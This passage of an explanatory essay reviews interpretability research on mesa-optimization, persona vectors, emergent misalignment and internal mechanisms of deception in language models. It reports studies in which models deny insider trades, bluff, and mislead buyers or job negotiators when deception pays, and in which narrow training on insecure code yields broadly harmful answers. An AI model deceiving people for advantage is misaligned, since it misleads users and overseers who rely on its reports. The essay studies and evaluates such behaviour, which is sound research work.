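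Suppose a prompt contains pairs (x_i, y_i), where each x_i is a list of numbers and y_i is a weighted sum of them, using the same hidden weights every time. The model has to predict the y that goes with a new list, x_q. One way to solve this is to start with a guess of w = 0 for the hidden weights and take one step of gradient descent with step size η:

error(w) = ½ × [sum over i of (w · x_i − y_i)²]

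w after one step = η × [sum over i of y_i x_i]

prediction = w · x_q = η × [sum over i of y_i (x_i · x_q)]

An attention head can calculate the last line directly. Without a softmax, a head with query x_q, keys x_i and values y_i outputs the sum of each y_i times (x_i · x_q). The output matrix can supply η.

In a made-up example, the pairs are (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, with η = 1. One step gives w = (2, 3), so the prediction for (1, 1) is 5. The attention head gets the same answer by adding 2 × 1 and 3 × 1. For the input (0, 1), only the second pair matches, so the head returns 3. In this case, a step of gradient descent is equivalent to finding a matching item and copying its label, much as an induction head does.

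When von Oswald and colleagues trained small attention-only transformers on problems of this kind, the one-layer models closely matched gradient descent, and deeper models behaved like several steps of an improved version of it. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023), a follow-up by an overlapping group, reported gradient-based procedures in transformers that predict sequences generated by simple equations, and described them using Hubinger and colleagues' term, mesa-optimization. The evidence for large language models is weaker, because the exact match depends on linear problems and simplified attention. It also isn't obvious how a model that gives the antonym of a word could be described as fitting a weighted sum.

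Even if large models did work this way, the procedure would be very different from an agent with a lasting goal. It reduces the error on examples in the current prompt, and would do so equally well whether the prompt was honest or dishonest. The fitted weights exist only while the model processes that prompt, so nothing carries over to the next one. The procedure also doesn't choose between actions, predict their effects on the world, or represent the training process.

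It's debatable whether the procedure counts as a mesa-optimizer. Belrose and Pope quote a definition in which an optimizer searches through possibilities for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. In the one-step case, the error formula appears in the researchers' analysis, while the network only multiplies and adds. The research is still relevant to the worry about mesa-optimization because it shows that training can produce a learning procedure that nobody wrote by hand. But the designers chose tasks on which such a procedure is close to the best possible solution.

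### Directions that change a model's character

Belrose and Pope's view leaves open which behavioural patterns matter most in unfamiliar situations. Research from 2025 on personas is relevant because it found single directions in the residual stream that change a model's behaviour across many unrelated questions.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They asked the models the same questions under instructions that encouraged a trait or discouraged it. The persona vector is the difference between two averages:

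persona vector = average activation on responses with the trait − average activation on responses without it

Adding the vector to the residual stream strengthened the trait. The researchers could also use it to predict changes in behaviour after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), because models that moved further along the vector tended to show more of the trait.

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. The feature that most strongly controlled the effect, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable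 characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the retrained models.

Neither study shows that a model has a lasting goal. A persona vector sets how a model behaves, as a function vector sets which task it performs. The misaligned models often gave openly harmful answers, whereas a deceptively aligned model would behave well until training ends. The results also fit one part of Belrose and Pope's view, that models learn patterns of behavior from text and people then describe these patterns as goals.

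However, the findings undermine a different part of the patchwork argument. If narrow training can shift a model's behavior across many contexts through one internal direction, then the model doesn't need a goal slot to behave badly in a consistent way. The findings also give some support to monitoring, since a single direction is easier to monitor than thousands of separate rules.

### Deceptive behaviour and deceptive mechanisms

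Researchers have plenty of evidence that language models sometimes mislead people, but much less about why. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit doing so. A quarter of the time, the system trades without admitting it. This looks like lying, but nothing in the system selects the false report because it misleads anyone.

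Shkolnikov's framework separates claims that are easy to confuse:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model had already made a hidden choice | Evidence from before anyone asked about it |
| The model preferred the false answer | A higher score for the false answer than for the true one, since random sampling can pick an unlikely token |
| It preferred the answer because it would mislead | A stronger preference when misleading the recipient brings an advantage |
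| The strategy originated in the model | Evidence that neither the prompt nor the training data supplied it |

A guessing game illustrates the first row. Someone asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number. If the model always picks its most likely token until that final question, its state up to that point is the same in every run. If random sampling then makes it answer "7" in one run and "3" in another, it can't have chosen different numbers earlier.

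For the third row, Shkolnikov uses the trading example. Denying a trade that happened protects the model's gains, while admitting to one that never happened brings no advantage. A model that favours both falsehoods equally is just unreliable, but one that favours only the false denial shows some sensitivity to the benefits of deception. In experiments on two families of open models, some deceptive-looking behaviour occurred without the mechanism it seemed to imply. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed how much the model favoured a misleading answer.

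The last row sets a standard that may be impossible to meet, because everything a model does comes from its training and its context. For safety, it matters more whether a deceptive strategy persists when the prompt no longer encourages it than whether the model invented it. Shkolnikov accepts that deception copied from training data can be harmful.

Some interpretability studies look directly for the mechanism of deception. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) credits Yang and Buzsaki (2025) with identifying attention heads that matter when a model lies on instruction, but argues that this tells us little about deception without instruction. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used transcoders, which replace MLP layers with more interpretable features, on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Strengthening or weakening deception-related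 features predictably shifted the model's answers between deceptive and non-deceptive. This shows that the features can control deceptive output, but a feature for talking about lies could have the same effect as one for deciding to lie.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, provide the best evidence for a reusable component. They put four models that write out their reasoning, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, into five situations where deception pays but nobody asks for it: a bluffing card game, guiding someone through a maze, giving investment advice, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. They then cut each piece of reasoning off after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception:

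deception rate after sentence k = deceptive continuations / 50

The researchers defined a deceptive commitment as a rise of more than 30 percentage points in the share of deceptive continuations from before a sentence to after it. For example, if 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive before the sentence and 30 of 50 are deceptive after it, the rate rises from 20% to 60%. These commitments typically came a little after the middle of the reasoning. But only 16.0% of the deceptive reasoning traces from GPT-OSS-20B contained one, compared with 58.2% for a distilled seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, so not every deceptive trace has a clear moment of decision.

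The words in the reasoning predicted commitment poorly in a new situation, and changes in attention patterns predicted it better. Merrill and Srivastava also found that patching certain sets of fewer than 10% of a model's attention heads reduced deceptive commitment. Heads selected in one situation had this effect in the others too, which suggests that they don't encode rules about cars or card games.

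It's less clear that the heads are specific to deception. Ten percent of an eight-billion-parameter model's heads is about 100, enough to include many that matter for any decision. Patching them on equally difficult honest choices would help distinguish a mechanism for deception from one for committing to a plan. The labels also mix deception with error, since the maze guide counts as deceptive whenever it recommends a move that isn't on a shortest path, even if it misread the maze. In all five situations, the prompt's scenario supplies the reason to deceive, so the heads could be general across situations without serving any goal that lasts beyond them.
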